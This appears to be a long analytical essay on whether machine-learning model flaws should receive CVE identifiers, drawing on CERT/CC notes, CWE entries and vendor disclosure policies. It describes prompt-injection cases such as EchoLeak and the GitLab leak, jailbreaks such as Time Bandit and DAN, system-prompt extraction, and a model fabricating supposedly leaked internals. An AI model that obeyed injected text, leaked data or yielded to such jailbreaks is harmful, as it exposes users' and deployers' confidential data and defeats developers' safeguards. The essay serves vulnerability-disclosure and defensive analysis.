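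Spring and colleagues also worried that researchers would share fewer models, which could slow research because others build on published models. A researcher might see a CVE ID as a mark against their work, especially when nobody can tell them which code to change, and might trust security teams less as a result.

The authors offered no direct evidence for this effect but gave two reasons to think the groups could work together. Medical device makers had gradually built a relationship with security teams, helped by US regulations and an industry information-sharing group. OpenAI had released its language model GPT-2 in stages over six months, which the authors described as an attempt at coordinated disclosure. The second example is weak because OpenAI was limiting access to a model, which is what the authors feared researchers would do.

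Open-source software offers a better comparison. Google's security audits of TensorFlow led to a jump in AI-related CVE entries, from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, according to *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues for the security company Trend Micro. Google continued to publish TensorFlow, so a large number of CVE entries does not necessarily stop a developer from sharing software. But Google could patch ordinary bugs and close the entries. A university researcher who has no security staff and a model that can't be fixed has more reason to keep the model private.

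### How many IDs

Spring and colleagues estimated that flaws in models would add no more than several hundred CVE IDs a year, but they gave no calculation. The figure is hard to reconcile with their other predictions, that models would need several orders of magnitude more IDs than algorithms and that every released system would have at least one. The estimate is plausible only if CNAs limit IDs to demonstrated attacks on widely used models.

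The number of AI-related CVE entries is now far above Spring and colleagues' estimate, but most of the entries are for ordinary bugs in hardware and software, which the estimate excluded. Girnus and colleagues counted 2,130 AI-related entries in 2025, 4.4% of that year's total, and forecast between 2,800 and 3,600 for 2026. Just over half of the entries since 2018 involve graphics processors and other AI hardware, including their drivers, and about a quarter involve machine-learning frameworks. Among the entries with a recorded weakness type, the most common was cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run malicious code.

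Girnus and colleagues did not count flaws in model behaviour separately. Their closest category, "AI model security", covers both adversarial manipulation and bugs in the software that runs models. They forecast 400 to 600 entries in this category for 2026, an increase of 15% to 73%, which implies about 350 in 2025. Even if all of these were flaws in model behaviour, the number would fit the 2020 estimate. Some behavioural flaws may be in other categories, such as the 263 entries for AI agents.

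CVE records that credit AI with finding a bug are a separate matter, because the bug may be in any sort of software. *SoK* (2026), a study of how well language models find software vulnerabilities, reports that records crediting such systems grew at a rate of 8.8 times a year between July 2025 and September 2026.

The low number of model entries doesn't confirm the estimate, because CNAs have not routinely assigned IDs to trained models. They have plenty of material to consider. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) identified 312,868 security-related discussions on GitHub and on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Fewer than 0.1% of them, or about 300 at most, had CVE IDs. The total doesn't show how many IDs are missing, because many of the discussions may be about the same problems, and they cover software and data as well as models.

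The number of extra IDs is a weaker objection than it was in 2020. Another 500 would have added 2.5% to the roughly 20,000 issued in 2019, but would add only about 0.5% to the 96,000 forecast for 2026. The larger burden is the work that each ID creates for organisations that have no fix to install.

### More specific advice

A model-level entry might at least include steps those organisations could take in the meantime. For VU#425163, CERT/CC could give only general advice, such as filtering inputs or monitoring the model. For CVE-tee, Spring and colleagues suggested requiring people to wear a uniform and having staff enforce the rule. They also suggested switching to infrared cameras and a detector trained on infrared images. An attacker would then need clothing with a thermal pattern, which is harder to make than a printed shirt.

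This is a real advantage, although much of it comes from describing a particular attack. CERT/CC could publish the same suggestions in a note without a CVE ID. The ID would help staff match the advice to a model in their inventory, if the inventory lists models. They would still have to decide what suited their site, since a factory can require uniforms but the operator of a street camera can't. The advice can also become outdated. The limits of the 2019 shirt suggest watching people from several angles, but Hu and colleagues designed a fabric to defeat that.

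### Two real identifiers

Some CVE IDs already involve the behaviour of trained models. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 13* (2019) listed CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Face ID, the iPhone's facial recognition system. Someone could unlock the phone with a 3D model made to look like its owner. Apple wrote that it had addressed the issue "by improving Face ID machine learning models" and credited Wish Wu, a security researcher at the payments company Ant Financial.

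Spring and colleagues mentioned this entry as a possible precedent but invented CVE-tee because Apple had not explained what it changed. According to Biometric Update's *Black Hat presentation on spoofing Face ID cancelled over incomplete research*, Wu had planned a conference talk on defeating Face ID earlier that year, but Ant Financial called the work incomplete and asked for the talk to be withdrawn. It is unclear whether the talk was about the same flaw.

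Apple assigned the ID itself, according to *CVE-2019-8760* (2019), a copy of the record kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. The record lists every version of iOS before 13 as affected and does not identify a particular machine-learning model. An IT department can deal with it like any other entry, by updating the phones.

However, Apple later issued another ID with almost the same description, the CVE Program's *CVE-2021-30863* (2021), and fixed that flaw in iOS 15 with improved "anti-spoofing models". It did the same in iOS 17, according to the CVE Program's *CVE-2023-41069* (2024). The records do not show whether the old attack still worked or someone had found a new one.

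Under Apple's approach, IDs need not stay open forever, because a supplier can close an ID when it releases an improved model and issue another if someone later defeats that model. But a closed ID may give customers too much confidence. Three entries in about four years suggest that improving the model did not make Face ID immune to 3D models of its users' faces.

The other case is Proofpoint Email Protection, an email filter that wrote its spam classifier's scores into message headers. An attacker who collected enough scores could train a copy of the classifier and use it to learn how to write emails that would score well. According to the CVE Program's *CVE-2019-20634*, MITRE rather than Proofpoint assigned the ID in March 2020. The flaw's severity score is only 3.7 out of 10.

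Proofpoint played down the danger in its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020). It pointed out that the classifier handled spam, not malware, that it updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that most customers also used a newer filter that the attack could not copy. But it accepted that all versions of Email Protection were affected. It advised customers to block mail to non-existent addresses, so that attackers would not receive bounce messages containing scores. Customers could also remove the scores from the headers altogether, though neither step changes the model.

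It is therefore debatable whether this is a flaw in the model. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the entry in the National Vulnerability Database, lists the weakness type as "Incorrect Comparison", which describes the attack poorly. AVID, a separate database of AI vulnerabilities, classifies it as an adversarial example. The severity score counts only a minor loss of confidentiality, as if the leaked scores were the whole problem. If they are, removing the header fixes it. If the vulnerability is instead that attackers can write emails that get past the filter, hiding the scores only makes this harder. A CNA might refuse an ID for such evasion today, under the newer rule on imperfect detection.

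Both entries were possible because each concerns a named product with a supplier and a security function. No written rule was needed to establish that a stranger with a model of the owner's face must not be able to unlock the phone. Customers could also act, by installing an update or changing a setting. The supplier's agreement helped in Apple's case but was not essential, since MITRE assigned the Proofpoint ID itself.

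Suppliers now often invite reports of such flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI companies' disclosure policies, found that more than 80% of the policies' references to model extraction (copying a model through its outputs) described it as eligible for reporting. Accepting a report does not commit a company to requesting a CVE ID, but it makes it harder for the company to argue that the flaw is not its responsibility.

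CVE-tee has a named model and someone who maintains it, but it lacks an obvious security policy. The torchvision detector is a general-purpose model that finds people and dozens of other kinds of object, and it was not built specifically to catch people who are trying to hide. Whoever connects it to a security camera adds that requirement. Attaching the ID to a model therefore resolves the objection that nobody owns the flaw, but exposure still varies between deployments and there may still be no fix.

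Apple and MITRE attached their IDs to the product that contained the model. The thought experiments did not explore this option, which lies between the model and the wider world. A company that sold an intruder alarm using the torchvision detector would be in a similar position to Apple, with a version to list, customers to notify and a clear rule that intruders must not be able to avoid detection by changing their shirts. It might still argue that all intruder alarms are imperfect detectors, and a CNA might agree under the current rules.

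## Do jailbreaks, prompt injection and data leakage violate a security policy?

Face ID and Proofpoint's spam filter each had a security function, so it was easy to say which rule an attacker had broken. This is harder with generative models, which produce text or images on request, because several parties set rules for them. CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability does not specify whose security policy counts.

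Suppose a software firm builds an assistant for personnel departments on another company's large language model, which has learned from vast amounts of text to continue any text it receives. An employer runs the assistant and lets it read staff records. Four parties now have rules about what must not happen.

| Party | Possible rule | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | The model must not explain how to make a weapon | An employee talks the model into explaining it |
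| Maker of the application | Users see only the records they have permission to open | An employee gets a colleague's salary from the assistant |
| Deployer, here the employer | Nobody outside the company may read its files | An outsider's message makes the assistant send files out |
| Data subject, the person a record describes | Colleagues must not learn about an illness | The assistant mentions the illness to a colleague |

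CERT/CC's definition can cover all four, since a policy may be implicit. The data subject has the weakest claim. If the employer lets every manager search medical notes, a manager who does so breaks a rule the employee took for granted, but doesn't break any rule of the employer or the software firm. CERT/CC also describes a vulnerability as something that gives attackers abilities they would otherwise lack, and this manager already had permission. The software firm therefore has nothing to fix, though the employee may have a good privacy complaint.

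### Data leakage

GitLab makes software that programmers use to store code and track problems, called issues. A customer can mark an issue as private. Until GitLab fixed the flaw in early 2025, an attacker could use prompt injection to copy the contents of a private issue, according to the record for CVE-2024-3303 in GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a page in a public vulnerability database. The customer had chosen who could read the issue, and GitLab's software was supposed to enforce that choice, so the flaw violated both parties' rules. The violation would have been the same if a badly written web page had exposed the text.

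In this case prompt injection caused the data leakage, so a single flaw can involve both. *HackedGPT*, by the security company Tenable, describes seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques in ChatGPT, some of which also combine the two. Outsiders could have taken private information from users' chat histories and from the "memories" that ChatGPT keeps about them. In some scenarios the victim only had to ask ChatGPT a question. No employer had set access rules here, but users can expect that strangers will not read their conversations even without a written policy.

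It is less clear whether leaks of training data violate a security policy, because that depends largely on what protected the data before training. A model might memorise someone's phone number from a public web page and give it to anyone who asks. The person may dislike this, but no access rule protected the number. If the developer had trained the model on customers' private messages, a leak would have let strangers read messages that the customers had good reason to believe were confidential.

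Leaking a hidden system prompt, the instructions that an application's maker places ahead of each conversation, is a borderline case. In November 2026 VulnCheck, a security company that acts as a CNA, assigned CVE-2026-126767 to a flaw in OpsTree REMS. According to the record in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, logged-in users could get the product's chat assistant to reveal its system prompt. These users had permission to chat with the assistant, and the record mentions no other person's data. They went against only the maker's apparent wish to keep its instructions secret. VulnCheck's description adds that the instructions could help someone prepare further attacks, so the leak matters, but more as a step towards harm than as a harm in itself.

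### Prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, which prompt injection exploits. If a user asks for a summary of a document that contains an instruction, the model may follow that instruction.

The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's mail and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an attacker could exploit the flaw by sending an employee a single email. If the employee later asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email while preparing its answer, confidential information would go to the attacker's server without the employee clicking on anything. The attacker could not use Copilot directly and needed no account at the company.

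EchoLeak violated almost everyone's rules. The employer did not allow outsiders to read its files. Microsoft made Copilot available only to an organisation's own authenticated users, yet the attack let a stranger benefit from an employee's access to files. Anyone whose details were in the files would also have objected. The attack did not violate rules on forbidden content, because Copilot didn't have to produce anything offensive or dangerous for it to work.

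Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, discovered the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Microsoft was working on a fix by April and deployed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and Aim Labs published the details on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. The demonstration worked against a real product, but Microsoft had no evidence that criminals had used the exploit.

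Microsoft, which owns the product, assigned the CVE ID itself and so accepted the flaw as a vulnerability. The entry, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), describes it as "Ai command injection". Microsoft gave it a severity score of 9.3, and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The scores differ because Microsoft judged that the damage extended beyond the vulnerable component and included a slight loss of integrity, meaning unauthorised changes to data. An older copy of the record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), classifies the weakness as command injection, while Microsoft's entry now uses the broader type for injection in general. Both types are far older than language models, which suggests that Microsoft saw EchoLeak as a new form of a familiar problem.

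Prompt injection can also let an attacker take over a machine. In February 2025 the CERT Coordination Center published a note on PandasAI, a tool for querying data in ordinary language, because an attacker could use prompt injection to make it run any Python code. Security teams have long treated flaws that let an attacker run arbitrary code as vulnerabilities.

Some injections do no damage. A hidden sentence on a web page might make an assistant write its summary in rhyme. If the assistant's maker has a rule that only the user may give it orders, the injection violates that rule, just as a fraudster violates a bank's rule by choosing the output of its classifier. A security team would probably take no action over the rhyme itself, but it would want to know whether the assistant could read private files or send messages.

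### Jailbreaks

In a typical prompt injection, an outsider uses the model against its user, while in a jailbreak the user tries to get around the developer's restrictions. The distinction matters here because the two attacks harm different people and break different rules, but writers do not always make it. Reddy and Gujral, for example, classify "DAN", a role-playing trick that ChatGPT users employed to get around its content filters, as prompt injection.

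CERT/CC's vulnerability note *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) describes a jailbreak called "Time Bandit", which let users of ChatGPT-4o obtain instructions for making weapons or drugs. CERT/CC's staff reproduced the jailbreak several times. ChatGPT removed the tester's request, displayed a statement that the request violated usage policies, and then answered it. The statement is strong evidence that the user had broken one of the developer's explicit rules.

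CERT/CC called this a vulnerability that bypasses "the security and safety guidelines of OpenAI". But not every rule for a chatbot is a security policy. If a developer forbids its model to swear, a user who gets it to swear breaks an explicit rule without endangering anyone's security. Instructions for a weapon, however, could help the user harm other people. CERT/CC justified its concern on similar grounds, noting that a determined attacker could use such a jailbreak to mass-produce phishing emails and malware. The potential victims are people outside the system who may never have used ChatGPT, whereas EchoLeak threatened the organisation that ran Copilot.

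A jailbreak that affects only the user's own conversation could still count as a vulnerability. The term comes from phones, whose owners exploited software bugs to remove the manufacturer's restrictions. Apple has patched such bugs as vulnerabilities even though the "attacker" owned the device. However, malware could often use the same bugs against an unwilling owner, while a chatbot jailbreak that only produces text gives an outsider no comparable power over the user.

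In April 2025 CERT/CC published a second note, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*. One jailbreak worked on eight companies' services and the other on seven, with almost the same wording each time. CERT/CC considered them "of low severity on their own" but thought their reach increased the risk. Neither this note nor the one on Time Bandit lists a CVE ID.

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of one of the affected models, disputed CERT/CC's description. The finder's example appeared to include the model's system prompt and internal parameters, but DeepSeek replied that the model had hallucinated (made up) this material, so no information had leaked. It considered the case a traditional jailbreak, not an "architectural-level vulnerability", and promised to keep improving the model's protections. CERT/CC's note lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" even though the company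 accepted that a jailbreak had taken place, so DeepSeek evidently did not count a jailbreak as a vulnerability.

Its point about hallucination is a good one, whether or not jailbreaks violate a security policy. An analyst can compare a stolen file with the original, but a language model can invent a convincing "confidential" document. Anyone who reports a leak from a model needs to show that the information is real, and often only the supplier can confirm it.

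CERT/CC's low estimate of severity may not hold for more capable models. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (August 2026), Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who advocate better systems for reporting jailbreaks, describe an alleged jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that produced help with cyberattacks. It reportedly led the US government to suspend access to the model within days of its launch. Someone who jailbreaks such a model still breaks only the developer's rules, but the output may be far more dangerous than anything ChatGPT-4o could produce.

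### Outcome or mechanism

Analysts can classify jailbreaks, prompt injection and data leakage by what happens or by what causes it. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found support for both approaches in the vendors' policies.

Those who judge by outcome consider a leak of users' data a security failure, whatever caused it. Piao and colleagues give the example of a company that should pay to fix such a leak whether the attacker used prompt injection or SQL injection, an old technique for slipping commands into a database. CERT/CC's definition supports this approach because it doesn't depend on the cause.

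Those who judge by mechanism point out that vulnerability practice developed around faults in things that people design, write or configure. A model's behaviour comes from patterns it learned from data, and no one wrote the faulty part. OpenAI excluded model issues from its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws, on similar grounds, explaining that "they are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". This argument combines two claims, that the behaviour is of a different kind and that engineers cannot fix it directly. The second can also be true of an ordinary vulnerability, as it was of MD5.

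The two approaches agree about an agent, a model that can act through tools such as email, when it sends a user's private mail to an attacker. The outcome is that an outsider has obtained confidential messages. As for the mechanism, the model's tendency to follow a stranger's instructions is learned, but ordinary software gave it the stranger's text, the private mail and a way to send messages, and an engineer can change any of those. EchoLeak also depended on gaps in the conventional filters around Copilot, which a traditional security team would recognise.

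When a chatbot gives its own user text that the developer has forbidden, an analyst who looks at mechanism sees learned behaviour and no faulty component, and would send the report to whoever trains the model. An analyst who looks at outcome sees that the user got something the developer had ruled out, which is enough for CERT/CC to count it as a violation. But some security engineers recognise only loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as harmful outcomes. The chatbot has revealed no secret and altered no data, and it is still running, so these engineers would also say that its security has not failed. The disagreement over jailbreaks is therefore partly about whether a developer's rules on content count as a security policy, and studying how the model works will not settle that.

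The two approaches also disagree about a model that reproduces private messages from its training data, and judging by the outcome works better here. A customer whose messages have become public has suffered a breach of confidentiality. It would be strange for the company's security team to decline the case because the model learned the messages rather than copying them from a file. Under the CVE programme's current rules on types of technology, a CNA could not easily refuse an ID for that reason either.

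A flaw's mechanism is more useful for deciding who should handle the report. Piao and colleagues suggest, as a deliberate simplification, that software engineers handle traditional reports and data scientists handle those about AI. A company can accept that a leak is a vulnerability and still send the report to the people who train the model.

### Bias and low accuracy

Spring and colleagues set fairness and similar qualities aside in 2020. They recognised that machine-learning systems, including those used by governments, often embed bias and inequity, and that both engineers and legal scholars were struggling to remove them. But they wrote that making a system faithful to "a particular substantive policy choice" was not usually considered a security question. This convention reflects how the profession divides its work and doesn't follow from CERT/CC's definition, since a lender could easily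 adopt a written policy that its model must treat applicants from every district alike.

CERT/CC's working description sets a firmer boundary because it requires an attacker. A lending model can be inaccurate, or underrate applicants from one district, without anyone interfering with it. The underrated applicants have been wronged, but nobody has gained an ability that the lender meant to withhold.

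Vulnerabilities and quality problems are harder to tell apart when a security policy includes error rates. Suppose the error rate of the bank's identity-document classifier rises from 1% to 2%. The bank has a vulnerability if forgers caused the rise, but a quality problem if the cause is a popular new phone whose photographs the classifier handles badly. The people monitoring the classifier see the same error rate in both cases and may need weeks to find the cause.

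Attackers can also exploit bias. If a face-recognition system accepts impostors more often when the real customer is elderly, a thief is more likely to succeed by impersonating elderly customers. The unequal error rates are then both unfair and a security flaw, even though no one tampered with the model. An attacker who can add examples to the training data might also create the bias.

Some companies already invite reports about bias through their programmes for reporting security flaws. According to Piao and colleagues, the travel search company Skyscanner gives researchers a sample query for what it calls "AI Bias Testing".

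### What companies accept

Piao and colleagues' paper is a newer version of the study of disclosure policies that first appeared as *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. Their sample, after removing duplicates, was 264 companies from lists of AI products in nine categories compiled by Gartner, a market research company. They searched for each company's policy in websites' contact files for security researchers, on bug bounty platforms and through web searches. They found policies for 168 companies and no reporting channel for the other 96. Only 48 of the 264 companies, or 18%, explicitly mentioned flaws in AI.

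The researchers divided the relevant passages into 422 units, each expressing one idea. Two researchers independently classified 100 units chosen at random. Their agreement was strong, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. The first author then classified the rest. The researchers also counted how often companies placed each type of flaw in or out of scope.

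| Type of flaw | In scope | Total mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 10 | 90% |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 5 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 14 | 71% |
| Data leakage | 4 | 6 | 67% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 22 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 11 | 27% |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 7 | 14% |

The 27% figure is the share of policies addressing jailbreaks that accept them (three of eleven), not the share of all AI companies that do. One more such policy would have raised it to 36%. The paper's introduction gives 17% for hallucinations, but one in seven is 14%.

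The order of the table is still informative. Piao and colleagues think it supports judging flaws by outcome, because companies almost always accept flaws described in terms of a security goal, such as protecting data from unauthorised access, and tend to exclude those described by a fashionable name or by consequences outside traditional security. This does not explain why companies so often accept model extraction, which is also the name of a technique. A better explanation may be that model extraction harms the company itself. Google's policy refers to the "sensitive intellectual property" in its models. Companies generally accept flaws that let someone take their property or another customer's data, but are more reluctant when a user has only obtained text that the company would rather not have produced.

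The reasons companies gave for exclusions rest on more than one principle. In twelve of the 26 cases the researchers counted, the company judged the outcome, seeing too little demonstrable impact (eight) or a low risk (four). In the other fourteen, it described the behaviour as expected of a model (seven), impossible to reproduce consistently (five) or impossible to patch (two). Google gave both kinds of reason in its policy, which excluded jailbreaks because each one "impacts a user's own session" and because a complete mitigation might be infeasible.

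Piao and colleagues also sorted the companies into three groups. They called 46 companies (17%, or 16% in the paper's introduction) proactive because these explain which AI flaws they accept or where else to report them. Another 115 (44%) were silent, meaning their policies did not mention AI flaws, and 103 (39%) were restrictive. The label "restrictive" is misleading, since 96 of the 103 were the companies with no reporting channel for any kind of flaw, and only seven explicitly refused reports about AI. Companies in the silent group may still fix AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, did not mention them in its policy but had patched one that let attackers run code through prompt injection.

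The companies' priorities differ from the public's. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of reported AI incidents involving companies in the sample, but only 5% of companies accepted reports of such problems. The incident figures come from a public database that relies heavily on news coverage, so they probably overstate the share of harms that are easy to see, since a quiet theft of data may never reach the news.

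The policies in the study date from August 2025 or earlier. A year later, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) still excluded jailbreaks and other model content problems from their vulnerability programmes. Where these companies had programmes, they focused on traditional security problems such as stolen company data and access to other users' accounts. Google preferred to receive content complaints through buttons in its products.

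OpenAI and Anthropic both paid for jailbreaks that produced help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, although OpenAI had described this kind of flaw as unsuited to bug bounties. Researchers had to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. After the suspension of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic opened a separate, unpaid programme for jailbreaks that produce help with cyberattacks. Anyone can take part without a confidentiality agreement and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

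Anthropic's two programmes both cover users getting past a rule about dangerous content. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the newer programme is more open because of government pressure, not because the risks differ in severity. They are campaigning for more open reporting and do not cite Anthropic's own account of the decision. But it is hard to find a definition of a vulnerability that would explain why the two programmes have different rules.

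## When is a flaw a general weakness, and when an exploitable instance?

People who agree that a flaw violates a security policy can still describe it more or less broadly. A broad description of the prompt injection that exposed private issues in GitLab is that language models often follow instructions hidden in the text they read. This can help someone designing a new assistant decide which files it should be able to open, but it would not have helped GitLab's customers much. They needed the CVE record, which, according to GCVE, lists 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2 as the first versions without the flaw.

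A general weakness belongs in the CWE, and an exploitable instance of it belongs in a CVE record. A CNA that issues a CVE ID for a general weakness gives staff a task they can't complete, as CERT/CC's analysts feared would happen with gradient descent. Conversely, if a supplier dismisses a report as a known weakness of language models, its customers may never learn that their version leaks files.

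### The CWE entries for model behaviour

MITRE now lists four CWE entries as specific to AI. Only one of them, CWE-1039, existed when Spring and colleagues wrote their paper in 2020.

MITRE's *CWE-1039*, from 2018, covers products that use machine learning, or a similar automated method, to recognise complex inputs such as images and speech, but do not properly detect or handle inputs altered to cause a wrong answer. Because the entry applies to the whole product, a designer can address the weakness without making the model itself immune. For example, the product could call in a person when the model's confidence is unusually high or low, or compare the answers of several models.

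The entry gives no standard for "proper" handling. It suggests that attacks may succeed if developers use too little training data or testing, but CERT/CC knew of no practical solution to the same problem when it published VU#425163. An analyst could therefore find this weakness in almost any classifier that attackers can reach. The entry is also very general and has no more specific entries beneath it, so MITRE wants analysts to review it carefully before attaching it to a CVE record.

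A record that cites CWE-1039 need not involve a trained model. GCVE's *CWE-1039* includes CVE-2023-20071, a flaw that lets attackers bypass the policies that Cisco products enforce with Snort, an engine that detects network attacks. Snort mostly compares traffic with rules that people write.

MITRE rewrote much of CWE-1039 in April 2025. The entry now lists chatbots and generative AI among the affected technologies and gives jailbreaks, "better known as prompt injection attacks", as an example. This wording treats jailbreaks and prompt injection as the same attack, though they usually harm different people. The entry's main description fits a jailbreak only if one thinks of the model as mistaking a forbidden request for an acceptable one. A smaller revision in April 2026 changed the examples and the links to other entries.

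MITRE's *CWE-1426* covers products that use a generative model without adequately checking its output against the intended "security, content, or privacy policy". A working group wrote it in June and July 2024, and MITRE published it quickly, intending to expand it later. The entry includes content policy, so it covers the kind of rule that a jailbreak breaks. But it leaves open whether breaking such a rule is a security failure, because MITRE discourages analysts from using the entry to classify real vulnerabilities.

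MITRE worries that analysts will use CWE-1426 for any flaw involving a model's output. It describes prompt injection as an attack that works against many weaknesses, and recommends the older entry for command injection in most cases. If other software runs the model's output as code, it recommends the entry for code injection. Some CNAs have used CWE-1426 anyway. GCVE's *CWE-1426* counts three CVE records that cite it, including one for GitHub Copilot and the code editor Visual Studio Code. GCVE also files a flaw in Mattermost, a workplace messaging product, under this entry. A user could steal data through prompt injection because Mattermost had not restricted which domains the model could contact. That restriction was missing from ordinary software, and an analyst might reasonably have chosen an entry about access control.

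CWE-1427 followed in November 2024. It covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing that data from the developer's instructions. In MITRE's example, a program asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries. The user is supposed to type two identifiers, but an attacker adds a request for a pirate-style poem. The developer can prevent this by accepting only "CWE-" followed by digits.

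CWE-1427 covers less than its alternative name, "prompt injection", suggests. MITRE warns that a different weakness may be the root cause of a jailbreak, or of an attack in which the product wrongly trusts third-party text. EchoLeak could be an attack of the second kind. GCVE lists 19 CVE records that cite CWE-1427, but this count misses some prompt injections, including EchoLeak, because CNAs file them under other weakness types.

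MITRE's 2025 revisions to CWE-1427 changed its references, its examples and a note on how it relates to other weaknesses, but not its scope. CVE Find's *CWE-1427 Detail* (2024) dates the latest change to 30 April 2026. MITRE released a new grouping of AI entries that includes CWE-1427 on the same day, so the change may only have added a link to that grouping.

The newest of the four, MITRE's *CWE-1434*, appeared in September 2025 and covers badly chosen settings. For example, a higher "temperature" makes a model's output more varied, which makes a coding assistant more likely to recommend software packages that don't exist. An attacker who predicts an invented name can publish a malicious package under it. MITRE says such settings introduce a vulnerability if the product uses the results in security-critical decisions, because they could then violate the intended security policy. This is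 a useful way to separate weaknesses from vulnerabilities in general, since the same setting in a program that writes poems would be a weakness with no consequences for security.

MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, the grouping released in April 2026, contains these four entries and 13 ordinary software weaknesses that are common in AI products. MITRE acknowledges in it that attacks on AI are still difficult to distinguish from the weaknesses behind them. But it rejects the idea that learned behaviour is a separate category, since a weakness is insecure behaviour whether it comes from design, code, configuration or data. This weakens the claim that a flaw cannot belong in the existing system because nobody wrote the faulty part.

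The catalogue moved to version 5.0 in October 2026, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). Most of the changes concern the data format. One change lets an entry link a mitigation to a stage of AI development. CWE-1434 already links a mitigation to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model.

### How the CVE rules count flaws

The CVE Program's current rules mention AI only where they prohibit judging a case by its type of technology. The program's podcast, We Speak CVE, described this approach as "technology neutral" when the 2024 rules introduced it. A post on assigning IDs to AI-related vulnerabilities followed in February 2025. CNAs therefore mostly have to apply the general rules to models, and those rules differ in several ways from the 2020 version.

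| Situation | 2020 rules | Current rules |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier could fix two flaws separately | CNAs must assign separate IDs | CNAs should assign separate IDs |
| A CNA is unsure whether the fixes are separate | One ID | One ID |
| Several products share the vulnerable code | One ID | One ID |
| The products do not share vulnerable code | CNAs must assign separate IDs | CNAs should assign separate IDs |
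| The products rely on a shared specification | One ID if nobody can use it securely, otherwise one per vulnerable implementation | Unchanged |
| A fix is incomplete | No specific rule | CNAs may use the old ID or a new one |

The counting rules have become slightly more flexible, but the rules for hosted services, which run on the supplier's own machines, have changed more. In 2020 a CNA could not assign an ID to a flaw in another company's hosted service. CERT/CC would have had to refuse one for a jailbreak of ChatGPT, however serious. A company could assign an ID to a flaw in its own hosted service only if customers or others had to act to resolve it. EchoLeak would not have qualified, because Microsoft fixed Copilot on its own servers. The current rules drop both restrictions and give CNAs a tag for records that concern only hosted services.

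The supplier's opinion also carries less weight than it did in 2020, when CNAs had to accept a flaw as a vulnerability if the product's owner did. This is now only a recommendation. A supplier also cannot block an ID by refusing to assign one. If the flaw is already public, an organisation above the CNA in the programme's hierarchy must decide whether it is a vulnerability and, if so, have another CNA assign the ID.

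The rules use "independently fixable" to count flaws. The 2020 version defines the term as fixable without also fixing any other reported vulnerability. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which assigns IDs for software related to the Erlang programming language, uses the same words in its checklist, but to decide whether a flaw should get an ID at all. The checklist requires that a change "in the affected product itself" can address the flaw.

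The difference matters for trained models. Under the foundation's requirement, a CNA could refuse an ID because a product's maker cannot change the model inside it. The programme's rules do not support such a refusal, since CNAs should assign IDs whether or not a fix is available.

### A test for exploitable instances

Taken together, the rules suggest four questions to ask about a report.

1. Can the finder name a product and version?
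2. Which security policy does the attack violate?
3. Can someone else repeat the demonstration?
4. Could this supplier stop the violation by changing its own product, without waiting for anyone else?

Hosted chatbots make the first question harder to answer, because a company can change the model without giving the service a new version number. The rules allow CNAs to identify a product by date, so a finder can report that an attack worked on a named service on a particular day. The policy in the second question may be unwritten, but the analyst should be able to state it in a sentence and say whose policy it is.

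Repeating a demonstration is less straightforward with a language model than with most software, since the same prompt can produce different answers. If a jailbreak works on one attempt in ten, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing it work at least once in n attempts is

1 − 0.9ⁿ.

If an attack works one time in ten, an analyst who tries it five times has only a 41% chance of seeing it work, and would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance. Failure to reproduce the attack in a few attempts is therefore weak evidence against the finder's claim. The attack is still serious if the attacker can keep trying. Reports should give the number of attempts and successes, along with the settings used.

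A report that lacks a product or a policy does not describe an exploitable instance, though it may describe a weakness. If the product and policy are clear but nobody can repeat the attack, the finder needs to supply more evidence. A "no" to the fourth question suggests that the cause may lie in another supplier's component or in a technique that everyone uses. The flaw could still get an ID, but the analyst should check for these causes before blaming the product.

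| Case | Product and version | Policy | Repeatable | Supplier's own change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility to adversarial inputs in general | None | Varies by product | Only on particular models | None known that removes it |
| A sticker that defeats one named detector | Yes | Depends on the detector's use | Yes, on that version | Usually possible |
| A jailbreak phrase that works on many models | Several | Each developer's content rules | Yes, service by service | Possible for each developer |
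| An assistant that leaks files through injected text | Yes | Outsiders must not read the files | Yes | Possible |

Susceptibility in general is a weakness and belongs under CWE-1039. VU#425163 describes it well but names no product that an administrator could look up. Demonstrations on hundreds of models would strengthen the case that the weakness is widespread, but they wouldn't turn it into an instance. Each demonstration might, however, reveal a separate instance in the attacked model.

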